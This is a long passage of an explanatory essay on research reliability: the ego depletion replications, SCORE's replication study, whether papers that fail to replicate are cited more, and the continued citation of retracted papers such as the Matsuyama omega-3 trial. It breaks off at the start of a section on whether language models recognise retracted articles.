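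Researchers at the University of Miami had struggled to produce the effect, so they re-examined the 2010 meta-analysis for signs of publication bias. One sign is that small studies report larger effects than large ones. Results from small studies should vary more, but around the same average, so a higher average probably means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Statisticians can fit a line through the results and extend it to a hypothetical study large enough to have no random error, which gives an estimate of the effect without the bias. In 2015 Carter and colleagues published more such tests and concluded that self-control does not seem to rely on a limited resource.

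Defenders of the theory criticised these methods, with some reason. Small studies can show larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, for instance if researchers recruit fewer people when their experimental manipulation is strong. A statistical correction also can't recover unpublished results. To settle the matter, psychologists needed new studies that would be published whatever the results.

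### The laboratories test it together

Hagger, who had led the 2010 meta-analysis, also led the first of these studies. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) reports that 23 laboratories preregistered their methods and analysis, ran the same experiment on 2,141 people, and found an effect size of d = 0.04.

Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two leading proponents of ego depletion, replied that the laboratories had used the wrong task. The task came from a study by Sripada and colleagues, and few other depletion researchers had used it. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* granted they had a point but doubted they would have questioned the task if the results had been positive. Baumeister and Vohs also planned their own multi-site replication, which was a better response than arguing about the old one.

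Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, which the participating laboratories then rated. In one version of the experiment, people crossed out every letter "e" in a text, then either continued or switched to a more complicated rule. Afterwards they tried to trace figures without lifting the pen, though two of the figures were impossible to trace that way. In the other version, people wrote a story about a recent trip, half of them without using any word containing an A or an N, and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. The main analysis included 2,461 of them after preregistered exclusions and found an effect of d = 0.06.

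| Evidence | Participants | d (95% confidence interval) | Chance that a non-depleted person does better than a depleted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radish experiment, 1998 | 44 | 1.79 | 90% |
| Meta-analysis, 2010 | 83 studies | 0.62 | 67% |
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) | 51% |
| 12 laboratories, 2021 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 2,461 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 52% |

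People in the depletion condition rated the first task as much more effortful (d = 1.64) and frustrating (d = 1.14) than the control group did, which weakens a possible objection from proponents that the task was too easy to deplete anyone. The difference in effort was 3.09 for the writing task, in which people had to avoid two common letters, and 0.46 for the crossing-out task. Yet the writing task had the smaller effect on later performance, 0.01 compared with 0.12. The two versions measured performance differently and the gap could be chance, but if a weak manipulation explained the results, the harder version should have had the larger effect.

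Proponents have a better argument based on fatigue. The harder tasks made people only slightly more tired (d = 0.24), and depletion seemed to have a larger effect on those who reported more fatigue. But that analysis was exploratory, and participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so someone who had just struggled with it might well have remembered the first as more tiring.

The theory had also changed. In their 2016 review, Baumeister and Vohs suggested that people start conserving energy long before it runs out, and can spend more of it when a task matters enough. This makes the theory more plausible biologically but harder to test, because a null result could mean that participants drew on their reserves. Vohs and colleagues acknowledge that theories of depletion generally don't specify whether the effect depends on the task.

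There may still be a very small effect. Twelve laboratories repeated a recent experiment that had found a medium-sized one, and *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a significant d of 0.10, or 0.16 without people who might have answered at random. In the 36-laboratory study, an analysis of all participants gave a significant d of 0.08. That study's main preregistered analysis favoured no effect, with data 4.4 times more likely if the effect was zero than if it was around 0.30, a value roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 results. But those data are also compatible with an effect of 0.06, and a single experiment would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so an experiment with 40 people could not have shown that it exists.

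### How a small effect collects so much support

The results from the 36 laboratories also show how publication bias could have produced the earlier literature. Judging by the confidence intervals, only one laboratory found a significant effect in the predicted direction (d = 0.54, with 82 participants), which is about as many as chance alone would produce. If the laboratories had worked separately and journals had published only the significant result, readers would have seen one successful study with an effect close to the 2010 average.

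Publication bias alone is not enough to explain such a large literature. If there is no effect, one study in 40 will be significant in the predicted direction, so a hundred such results would take about 4,000 attempts. Psychologists are unlikely to have run that many. If there is a small true effect (d = 0.2) and each group has 20 people, about 9% of studies will succeed, so a hundred successes would take about 1,100 attempts. If researchers can also choose among ten independent outcomes in each study, they will need fewer than 200. Ten independent outcomes is an extreme assumption because real outcomes overlap, but a few choices per study would still reduce the number of attempts a lot.

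One such choice arose in the figure-tracing task, where the registered measure combined the time people spent with the number of attempts they made. The effect on that measure was not significant, but the effect on time alone was (d = 0.15), as depleted people gave up about 27 seconds sooner, out of nearly 17 minutes. A psychologist without a registered plan could have reported only the time, sincerely believing it was the better measure of persistence. Whether to exclude participants was another such choice, since the overall result became significant when everyone was kept.

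A psychologist whose experiment fails has good reason to suspect the task or the sample, because so many colleagues have reported success. They try again with a different task and publish the version that works. Each published success makes the next failure look more like an experimental mistake, much as happened with the laboratories that could not find Aβ*56.

### SCORE's replications

Replicators chose ego depletion partly because people already doubted it, so it can't show how often published findings fail. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Only about 36% of the replications were statistically significant, and the effects were about half as large as the original effects. The project covered only psychology papers from 2008.

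SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether people and machines could predict which findings would replicate, which required a large set of replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology.

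SCORE's organisers drew 3,900 papers at random and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Which studies they replicated was not random but depended on cost and on who volunteered, and expensive studies may replicate more or less often than cheap ones. Independent reviewers checked each plan before the work began, along with an original author if one agreed. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not used.

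About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated by the usual standard, which is a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Each paper has equal weight, so a paper with three claims of which two replicated counts as two thirds of a success. If all the true effects were zero, chance would produce significant reversals in only about 2.5% of cases, so some of these effects probably differ between populations or settings.

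The effects also shrank. The median correlation, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one factor that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Psychology's replication rate was 49.0%, compared with 42.5% in economics and 63.1% in education, but the differences were not significant and education contributed only 13 papers. Later papers did not replicate significantly more often than earlier ones.

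The headline figure of 49.3% depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval. A large replication has a narrow interval, so a real effect can fail this test because the original study overstated its size. The most generous requires only that the combined result of both studies be statistically significant. This favors success because the original result counts toward the total, and every original result in the sample was positive. The 49.3% is also the median of the thirteen rates, so it's a reasonable summary, but it doesn't mean that half of findings are false.

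SCORE also tested how much results depend on the analyst's choices. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of cases but got nearly the same effect size in only 34%. The analysts' choices therefore changed the effect size more often than the conclusion, but about a quarter of the analyses could have led to a paper with a different conclusion.

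### Twelve years from publication to result

SCORE began in 2019 and published its replication results on 1 April 2026. For the papers that failed to replicate, the results appeared 7 to 17 years after publication, or about 12 years for a paper from the middle of the period. Twelve years is about four times the mean time to retraction that Joëts and Mignon calculated. The ethics approvals suggest that most of the replication work dates from 2019 to 2022, so a typical paper was tested about seven years after publication, and the result came out about five years later. Separate replications may have revealed some of the failures sooner.

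The 12 years also depend on when DARPA happened to fund the programme. Without it, many of these papers might never have been tested, and even SCORE finished testing only about 4% of the 3,900 papers it sampled. Checking a figure for duplication takes minutes, while a replication needs new participants or a new dataset, and a team willing to spend months testing someone else's idea.

### What a failed replication proves

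A replication can fail by chance. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often a result would reach significance again in a study of the same size. For findings with a p-value of exactly 0.05, the probability was between 10% and 25%, depending on the field. In experimental economics, the best of the three fields they compared, a finding needed a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance again.

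Of 100 findings from experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, an estimated 16 have a true effect close to zero. If researchers repeated all 100 studies, about 75 would fail to replicate, including nearly all of those 16. The other 59 or so failures would involve effects that are not close to zero, so a single failure raises the probability of a near-zero effect only from 16% to 21%. A success is more informative and lowers the probability from 16% to 2%, because a near-zero effect seldom produces a significant result twice in the same direction.

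Vu and Faridani attribute these low rates to low power, not publication bias. This doesn't contradict the criticism of the 2010 meta-analysis. Once a reader knows a study's p-value, the number of other studies that stayed unpublished makes no difference, but it does matter when averaging the published ones.

SCORE's failed replications are stronger evidence than these because its replications were larger, with a median of 545 participants compared with 206 in the original studies. Their median power to detect an effect of the original size was 99.6%, but the original effect sizes were probably inflated. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people has only about 65% power to detect it.

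Replicators also have to decide which features of the original study to keep, and a wrong choice can hide a real effect. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice depends on an assumption about why the original result occurred. A replication can also fail because the replicators made a mistake, and a successful one doesn't prove the finding, because both studies may share the same faulty measure.

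These objections are weaker for ego depletion. Bad luck can't explain why an effect of 0.62 fell to 0.04 in a sample of more than 2,000 people, and the 2021 study used tasks that experts on depletion had proposed. Another task might work better, but its supporters would have to show that in a large preregistered study. The detection lag was about 17 years, if the 2015 critique counts as the first specific evidence. The correction lag may never end, because the radish eaters may really have given up sooner, in which case the journal has nothing to correct.

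## Whether papers that fail to replicate are cited more

A finding that fails to replicate loses influence only if other researchers stop relying on it. Researchers usually measure this by counting citations, although authors sometimes cite a paper to criticise it. In 2021 two economists reported that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated, and that the gap persisted after the failures became public. Later analyses cast doubt on whether the gap exists outside the economists' sample, but most found that a failed replication only slightly reduces a paper's citations.

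### A gap of 153 citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used the results of three projects that had repeated experiments from leading journals. Their sample had 80 papers, with 41 from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Experts had bet on whether each paper would replicate. Forty did, meaning the replication found a significant effect in the original direction.

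By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations on Google Scholar than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, although it did not differ significantly between the three projects. It remained when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy adjusted for the field, the number of authors, the share of male authors, and the location and language of the experiment.

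Some of the extra citations could have come from authors warning about the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 papers that cited the failed findings after the replication results came out. Only 12% acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence. The share was 15% for *Nature* and *Science*, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

### How "153 more" became "153 times more"

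Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less", meaning they receive 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, claimed that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more", and "300 times more" in *Nature* and *Science*, which reads as multiplication. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* repeated the mistake at the top of the article, with "up to 300 times more often".

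A rough calculation shows that the papers that failed to replicate can't have received 153 times as many citations as those that replicated. The dataset lists 20,252 citing papers, or about 253 for each of the 80 papers. At a ratio of 153 to 1, the 40 papers that replicated would have averaged about three citations each, while articles in *Nature* and *Science* typically collect around 40 in a single year. If 153 is instead the difference between the two groups' averages, the 40 papers that failed had about 330 citations each and the others about 177, which is a little less than twice as many.

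Times Higher Education correctly reported the 16 extra citations a year but wrongly said that papers in *Nature* and *Science* that failed to replicate received 38 to 44 more citations a year than those that replicated. Those numbers are the journals' impact factors (the average yearly citations of all their recent papers), which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had given for comparison. Big Think's headline, *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*, gave the correct figure.

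### Whether reviewers relax their standards

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Experts could predict fairly well which papers would fail to replicate. If reviewers, who are also experts, had the same doubts and still recommended publication, they may have accepted less reliable evidence because the results were interesting. Interesting papers also attract citations, which would explain why papers that fail to replicate are cited more.

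They acknowledge that they could not test whether a manuscript's interest influenced its reviewers. They would have needed the reviewers' opinions of how interesting and how reliable each manuscript was, including rejected manuscripts, and they didn't have those opinions. They treated citations as a sign that a paper was interesting, so the citation gap can't also be evidence that interest influenced the reviewers.

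The experts' predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. A betting market combines the judgement of many people, whereas an editor usually hears from two or three reviewers. The experts also placed their bets after the papers were published. In psychology they did so several years later, when researchers had learned to distrust certain kinds of result that a reviewer in 2008 may not have doubted.

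The gap could arise even if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper. Surprising claims attract attention, but they are also less likely to be true. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, of which one in ten was true, 36% of the positive findings were false even with 80% power. If half of the ideas had been true, as might be the case for unsurprising ones, only about 6% of the positive findings would have been false. Surprising findings would therefore fail to replicate more often and also receive more citations.

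The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recommend registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's design before anyone collects data. This would help if reviewers are too lenient with exciting results. But if low power is the main cause of failed replications, as Vu and Faridani argue, journals would do more good by demanding stronger evidence, especially for surprising claims.

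Authors may also contribute to the gap. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade their readers, and so prefer papers with strong results that support their case. An exaggerated effect is more useful for this purpose than an accurate one, and more likely to shrink in a replication.

### A few heavily cited papers

The gap may not be real, because citations are so unevenly distributed that one paper can greatly change a group's average. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, and only 1.3% receive more than 50. In a group of 40 papers, a single paper with 6,120 extra citations would raise the average by 153. Only eight of the *Nature* and *Science* papers failed to replicate, so 2,400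 extra citations to one of them would raise that group's average by 300.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, objected to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of Poisson regression, a common model for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean. In Raff's version of their data, the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639. Under a Poisson model with that mean, the standard deviation would be about 21, but it was actually about 710. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of 40 papers would typically differ by about 160 citations by chance alone.

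That calculation understates the original study's evidence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated uncertainty with a method that does not rely on the Poisson assumption, and allowed for differences between the three projects, which removes some of the variation. But the method can be unreliable in a sample of only 80 papers with a few extreme values, so their p-value of 0.001 probably overstates the evidence.

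Raff could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80 papers, because their data file contained 139. The other 59 are probably the psychology papers without a betting market, which they left out of their main analysis. Raff analysed all 139 in several ways, sometimes adding medical papers, and never found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations. But his simplest analyses pool all the fields, which favours the papers that replicated. *Nature* and *Science* papers replicated more often than psychology papers, and they receive far more citations whether they replicate or not.

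Raff recognised this problem and built a second model that estimates the relationship between replication and citations separately for each field. He found no relationship in psychology, economics or the *Nature* and *Science* papers. In medicine and machine learning, the papers that replicated had more citations, but he had chosen many of the machine-learning papers because they interested him.

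The gap seems to disappear in psychology, the field with the largest sample. *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019) compared 99 papers using a model that widens the margin of error to match the variation in the data. Papers that replicated had 0.4% more citations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% fewer to 49% more, so a moderate gap in either direction is possible. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant. They say their overall result is similar when they include nearly all the psychology replications, but that result depends heavily on the other 39 papers, only 15 of which failed to replicate.

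Their result also depends on treating replication as a yes-or-no outcome. A replication with a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure even if its effect is nearly as large as the original effect. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the effect instead, replicating at full size was associated with 85 fewer citations than showing no effect, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Each project also repeated only one result per paper, not always the main one, and researchers may have cited the paper for something else.

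The evidence is therefore too weak to say that unreliable papers generally receive more citations, and there is little sign that they receive fewer. A larger test is difficult because most papers have no replication. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 prominent clinical studies and found suitable ones for only 24.

### Does a failed replication reduce later citations?

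A paper can lose citations after a failed replication and still have more citations than a paper that replicated, because it may have started with a large lead. To measure the loss, researchers have to estimate how many citations the paper would have received if nobody had reported the failure, which they have done in several ways.

| Study | Papers | Compared with | Years of follow-up | Change after failure |
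|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 | Papers that replicated | 1 to 4 | No significant change in the gap |
| Schafmeister | 95 | Several alternative groups | 5 or fewer | Little change |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 5, in four cases | Articles from the same journal and year | 3 to 5 | Small fall in favourable citations |
| von Hippel | 98 | Papers that replicated | 6 or fewer | 5% to 9% fall, not significant |
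| Coupé and Reed | 204 | Papers with positive or mixed replications | 3 to 5 | No fall detected |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 | The same papers before the failure | About 5 on average | 14% fall |

*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) and *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) both studied the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy drew about half of their papers from the same project, so although the three studies agree, they do not independently confirm one another.

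The studies may also have been too small to detect a decline. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that their method needs about 100 failed papers for an 80% chance of detecting the initial drop they found. The 2015 project had about 60. A non-significant fall of 5% to 9% is compatible with both no loss and a loss of 14%.

Clark and colleagues collected 228 psychology papers with failed replications and compared each paper's citations before and after the failure. Citations normally rise for a few years after publication and then decline, so they estimated the usual pattern for papers of each age and allowed it to differ between older and newer papers. After a failed replication, the papers received fewer citations than this pattern predicted. The average predicted count was 20.8 instead of 24.1, and the shortfall grew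 over time. The initial drop disappeared in one of the several other models they tried, but the growing decline appeared in all of them.

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, found no such decline in economics. They matched each replicated paper with unreplicated ones that had nearly the same number of citations in every year before the replication. A paper with 4, 6 and 9 citations in successive years would closely match one with 4, 7 and 9, but not one with 9, 6 and 4, even though the total is the same. They then checked whether papers with negative replications fell behind their matches more than papers with positive or mixed ones did. In their preferred analysis, the estimated effect of a negative result ranged from a loss of 0.4 citations a year to a gain of 1.7.

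This result mainly concerns obscure papers, because a paper with hundreds of citations is hard to match with a comparable one. The median replicated paper had 23 citations when it was replicated, but the median was only six among those that met the strictest matching standard. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, by Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, examined more prominent papers, which were criticized in comments in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. The comments had no effect on citations to the original papers, even when they identified substantive problems. In a survey, the people involved often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood.

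### How the comparison changes the answer

The 14% fall and the 5% to 9% fall could both be correct. Suppose two psychology papers would each normally receive 100 citations a year at their current age. One fails to replicate and receives 86. The other replicates but receives only 93, because psychologists have become wary of older experiments in general. Clark and colleagues would compare the first paper with its expected citations and calculate a 14% fall. Comparing it with the second paper gives a fall of about 7.5%, which is within von Hippel's range.

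Researchers may cite a paper less because they have grown wary of its whole field. *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) recounts what happened to social priming, the idea that subtle cues can influence behaviour without people noticing. Several replications failed, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote an open letter in 2012 about doubts in the field, and critics used statistical methods to question many of the published results. If citations to a priming paper then fell, nobody could say how much of the fall came from that paper's own failed replication. Clark and colleagues accept that their design can't separate these causes.

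Comparing papers that failed to replicate with papers that replicated avoids some of this problem. But if a successful replication brings a paper more citations, the difference between the two groups will exaggerate how many citations the failed papers lost.

Unreplicated papers are also a poor comparison, because any replication may bring publicity. Coupé and Reed estimated that replicated papers received between 0.5 and 2 more citations a year than the unreplicated papers they were matched with. Some of this difference may be because researchers chose to replicate papers that were about to become more popular anyway. But if replication does bring publicity, citations from new readers could hide a loss of credibility among earlier readers, some of whom stop citing the paper.

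The length of follow-up matters because articles take a long time to write and publish, so many that appear soon after a replication were finished before it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only one year of citation data from after the replications, 2019, for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, where they found the largest gap. Longer follow-up may partly explain why Clark and colleagues found a decline, but they had only about five years per paper on average. Coupé and Reed had at least five years for many of their papers and found no sign that the loss of citations grew over time. The choice of comparison group and the number of failed papers probably matter more than the length of follow-up.

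A larger analysis is under way at FORRT, a research community that maintains a library of replications. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) describes a study that draws on more than 1,000 replications from different fields. The study estimates how many citations each paper would have received had it not failed to replicate, using the paper's own citation history and matched control papers. Its size and method should reduce the problems of small samples and field-wide changes. The team presented preliminary results in May 2026, but the published abstract gives no figures, and FORRT's *Making Replications Count* lists the study only as a preregistration.

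Even this library is not a representative sample. In *Did you know this study was replicated?*, the same three researchers point out that replicators don't choose studies at random. The papers they choose may already be controversial, and readers of those papers may be quicker than most to notice a failed replication.

### Why so few authors mention the failure

Citation counts don't show whether citing authors still believe the finding. For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) therefore read the citing articles and classified each citation as favourable, unfavourable or neither. They chose four prominent cases, including ego depletion, in which several laboratories had jointly found almost no effect. The replications had between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the original studies.

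Favourable citations fell only slightly and unfavourable ones rose only slightly, although these cases should have produced a strong reaction. Most articles citing the original study did not cite the replication. About half of those that cited both and still favoured the original gave a reason for trusting it. Four hand-picked cases can't establish how common this is, but they show that even a large and well-publicised failure to replicate may have little effect on citations.

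Awareness of most failed replications is probably lower. Von Hippel found that less than 3% of articles citing the original studies also cited the replication attempt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figure was higher, at 12%, partly because they counted any acknowledgement of failed or mixed evidence, whatever its source. The 2015 project also reported all its replications in one article, so someone searching for a particular study could easily miss the result. According to Weinerova and colleagues, researchers may have to search the supplementary files of more than 20 large projects to find out whether anyone has repeated a study.

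Difficulty in finding replications can't be the whole explanation. The original researchers almost certainly knew that someone had repeated their work, yet the 2019 analysis of 99 psychology papers found no significant difference in how often they cited themselves. They may have disagreed with the replication, or cited their paper for something the replication had not tested.

FORRT has built a browser extension that displays known replications beside a paper in search results. It has also planned a randomised trial in which researchers notify preprint authors about replication studies. If notified authors change their citations more often than those who aren't notified, then papers that fail to replicate continue to be cited at least partly because authors don't know about the replications.

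## A retracted trial that kept being cited

Authors often keep citing retracted papers as sound evidence, even though a retraction should be easier to notice than a failed replication because the journal attaches a notice to the paper itself. A well-documented example is a trial of omega-3 fatty acids in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that makes breathing difficult. Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues published it in the journal *Chest* in December 2005, reporting that a diet rich in omega-3 reduced inflammation and helped patients exercise. *Chest* retracted the paper in October 2008 because Matsuyama's university had determined that he falsified data. The retraction took 2 years and 10 months, which was about average, but authors were still citing the trial in 2019.

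### Eleven years of citations

By the end of 2019, 148 publications had cited the trial, 116 of them after 2008. Researchers obtained and read 112 of the 116 and found that only five (4.5%) mentioned the retraction. People who had studied the trial's citations wrote three of the five. The other two were a survey of retracted drug research and a Cochrane review.

Of the 107 publications that did not mention the retraction, 44 described the trial's methods or results. One was a set of 2017 teaching materials for a European clinical nutrition course. Two doctoral theses cited the trial in 2019.

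The trial received 7 citations in the two years before its retraction and 14 in the two years after, according to the Web of Science database. *Chest* retracted it less than three years after publication, when citations are usually still rising, so the retraction probably didn't cause the increase. Nobody else had published a trial with the same aims, so an author who wanted evidence of that quality had nothing else to cite.

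### How the claim reached papers that never cited the trial

Another 2,542 publications cited at least one of the 148. Most of them probably took nothing from the trial. To find those that did, the researchers started with 35 publications from 2010 to 2019 that described its methods or results without mentioning the retraction. They then read 152 of the 161 publications that cited these 35, and judged that 23 (15%) may have repeated the false claim. Eighteen of the 23 cited the same 2012 review article.

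That review described the trial's results in detail and concluded that omega-3 supplements were "particularly beneficial" in COPD. In 2018 a study of lung damage from dust cited the review as evidence that omega-3 may help people with COPD. Checking the study's reference list for retracted papers would not have revealed the trial, because the study did not cite it directly. An Irish nutrition shop recommended omega-3 to athletes recovering from illness, based on another review that repeated the trial's results.

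### How authors miss a retraction

Authors may have saved a PDF before the retraction, and the saved copy doesn't change when the journal adds a notice. Many keep their papers in a reference manager, which stores references and inserts them into manuscripts, so an old reference can reappear in every new article they write. Others copy references from earlier papers without opening the originals.

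Some authors cite a paper before it is retracted but publish afterwards. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) cites a median of 224 days from submission to publication at medical journals, and a maximum of 1,034. This delay can explain citations in the first year or two after a retraction, but not the 2019 citations of the Matsuyama trial.

Even authors who looked up the trial could easily have missed the retraction notice. The researchers checked 12 websites and databases and found no full-text copy of the article labeled as retracted. The notice's heading did not include the article's title, and a search for that title on ScienceDirect, the publisher's own site, listed the notice 82nd among 194 results. Only one of eight databases reliably led from its record of the notice to the notice itself.

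Databases differ greatly in how well they label retracted papers. Hsiao and Schneider describe a test of about 150 retracted papers in which PubMed labelled every one and the nursing database CINAHL labelled none. Publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs on their own sites.

### Retracted papers in general

Hsiao and Schneider collected 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed and found 13,252 passages in open-access articles that cited them after the year of retraction. They searched for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the results by hand. Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The search would have missed an author who only called a paper discredited, so the true share may be a little higher.

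They also list earlier studies, some of which found much higher rates for famous retractions.

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Matsuyama trial | 112 | 4.5% |
| Papers in PubMed | 13,252 passages | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
| Two COVID-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

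The rate for Wakefield's paper was 38.2% between 2005 and 2010, when the journal had retracted only part of it. Publicity seems to help, but very few retractions get as much as these did.

Retracted papers on brain tumours also keep being cited. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, studied 582 retracted papers, of which 515 had been cited at least once. Of those 515, 462 (90%) were cited after retraction, and 182 (35%) were cited more often after retraction than before. These figures exaggerate the problem, because a paper retracted a year after publication may have had five more years to be cited. Citations per year mostly fell after retraction, and the median for papers retracted over misconduct dropped from 2.04 to 0.68.

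Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the papers aged. Gao and colleagues also counted citations from the day of retraction, so their counts include citations from articles already in press. They conclude that authors keep citing these papers as valid evidence, but they did not read the citing articles, so their counts can't show this.

In 2019 Mott and colleagues compared 218 retracted trials with similar unretracted ones and found that, a year after retraction, citations were 46% lower than expected. However, 154 of the retracted trials were by Fujii or Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist whose case was also widely reported.

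In 2026, Hugo Studd and three colleagues examined 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher, and found that journals' notices about the papers had almost no effect on citations. According to The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*, citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly whether or not the journal had published a notice. Studd's group thinks the notices came too late, after other authors had already absorbed the trials into the literature. They studied only one researcher's papers, and some of the notices were milder than a retraction. The two results are compatible if a retraction reduces citations mainly when it is well publicised.

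### Critical and harmless citations

Citing a retracted paper can be appropriate, for example to warn readers about it or to explain why a review excluded it. But few of the citations Hsiao and Schneider studied can be defended this way, because an author with either purpose would normally mention the retraction, and few did. Even among the 722 passages that mentioned it, 63% cited the paper simply as related work, while 9% used it as an example of bad science and 5% explained its exclusion.

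A better defence is that many citations are too superficial to do harm. Of the 107 publications that cited the Matsuyama trial without mentioning its retraction, 63 did not describe its methods or results. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, 79% of articles that cited a paper after its retraction mentioned it only once, compared with 70% of articles that cited one before its retraction. Many of these articles would make the same argument without the citation.

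Retracted data do the most harm when they affect a new result. More than a dozen studies used data from the COVID-19 paper that *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hundreds of peer-reviewed papers have cited a retracted study on COVID-19*. Avenell and colleagues examined the influence of 12 retracted trials, mainly in bone health, and concluded in 2019 that at least 8 of 23 reviews would reach different conclusions without them.

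Retraction Watch reports that Cochrane now checks its more than 9,500 reviews for retracted studies and has found dozens that include them. Cochrane's editors still have to work out how many of the conclusions would change without those studies. In a citation count, each of these reviews would carry the same weight as an article that mentioned a retracted trial once in its introduction.

### Wikipedia and patents

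Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. Citations that needed correcting went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years.

About 59% of the citations that Wikipedia's editors added after a paper's retraction mentioned the retraction, compared with 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers in biomedical articles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an encyclopedia is more likely than a biomedical article to cite a retracted paper while describing a scandal.

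The 3.68-year figure also depends on a strict definition of correction. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if it was removed or a visible warning was added to the article's text. A program called RetractionBot marks retracted papers in the reference list, so readers who checked the references may have seen a warning sooner. Articles with uncorrected citations had received more than 250 million page views by October 2024, but many of those readers would never have reached the sentence containing the citation.

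A study of US patents found that 401 of the 136,162 that cite scientific papers, or about 0.3%, cite retracted ones, according to Retraction Watch. In 92 cases the retraction came while the patent office was examining the application, and in 114 it came after the patent was granted. The other 195 patents apparently cited papers that journals had retracted before the application. Patents cite earlier work partly to show what is new about an invention, and a retracted paper can still be relevant to that. Four US patents list the Matsuyama trial as a reference but never discuss it.

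### Answers from language models

Language models learn from large collections of text that can include both a retracted paper and the news of its retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models connect the two. He used three models that people can download and run offline, and 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the article had been retracted.

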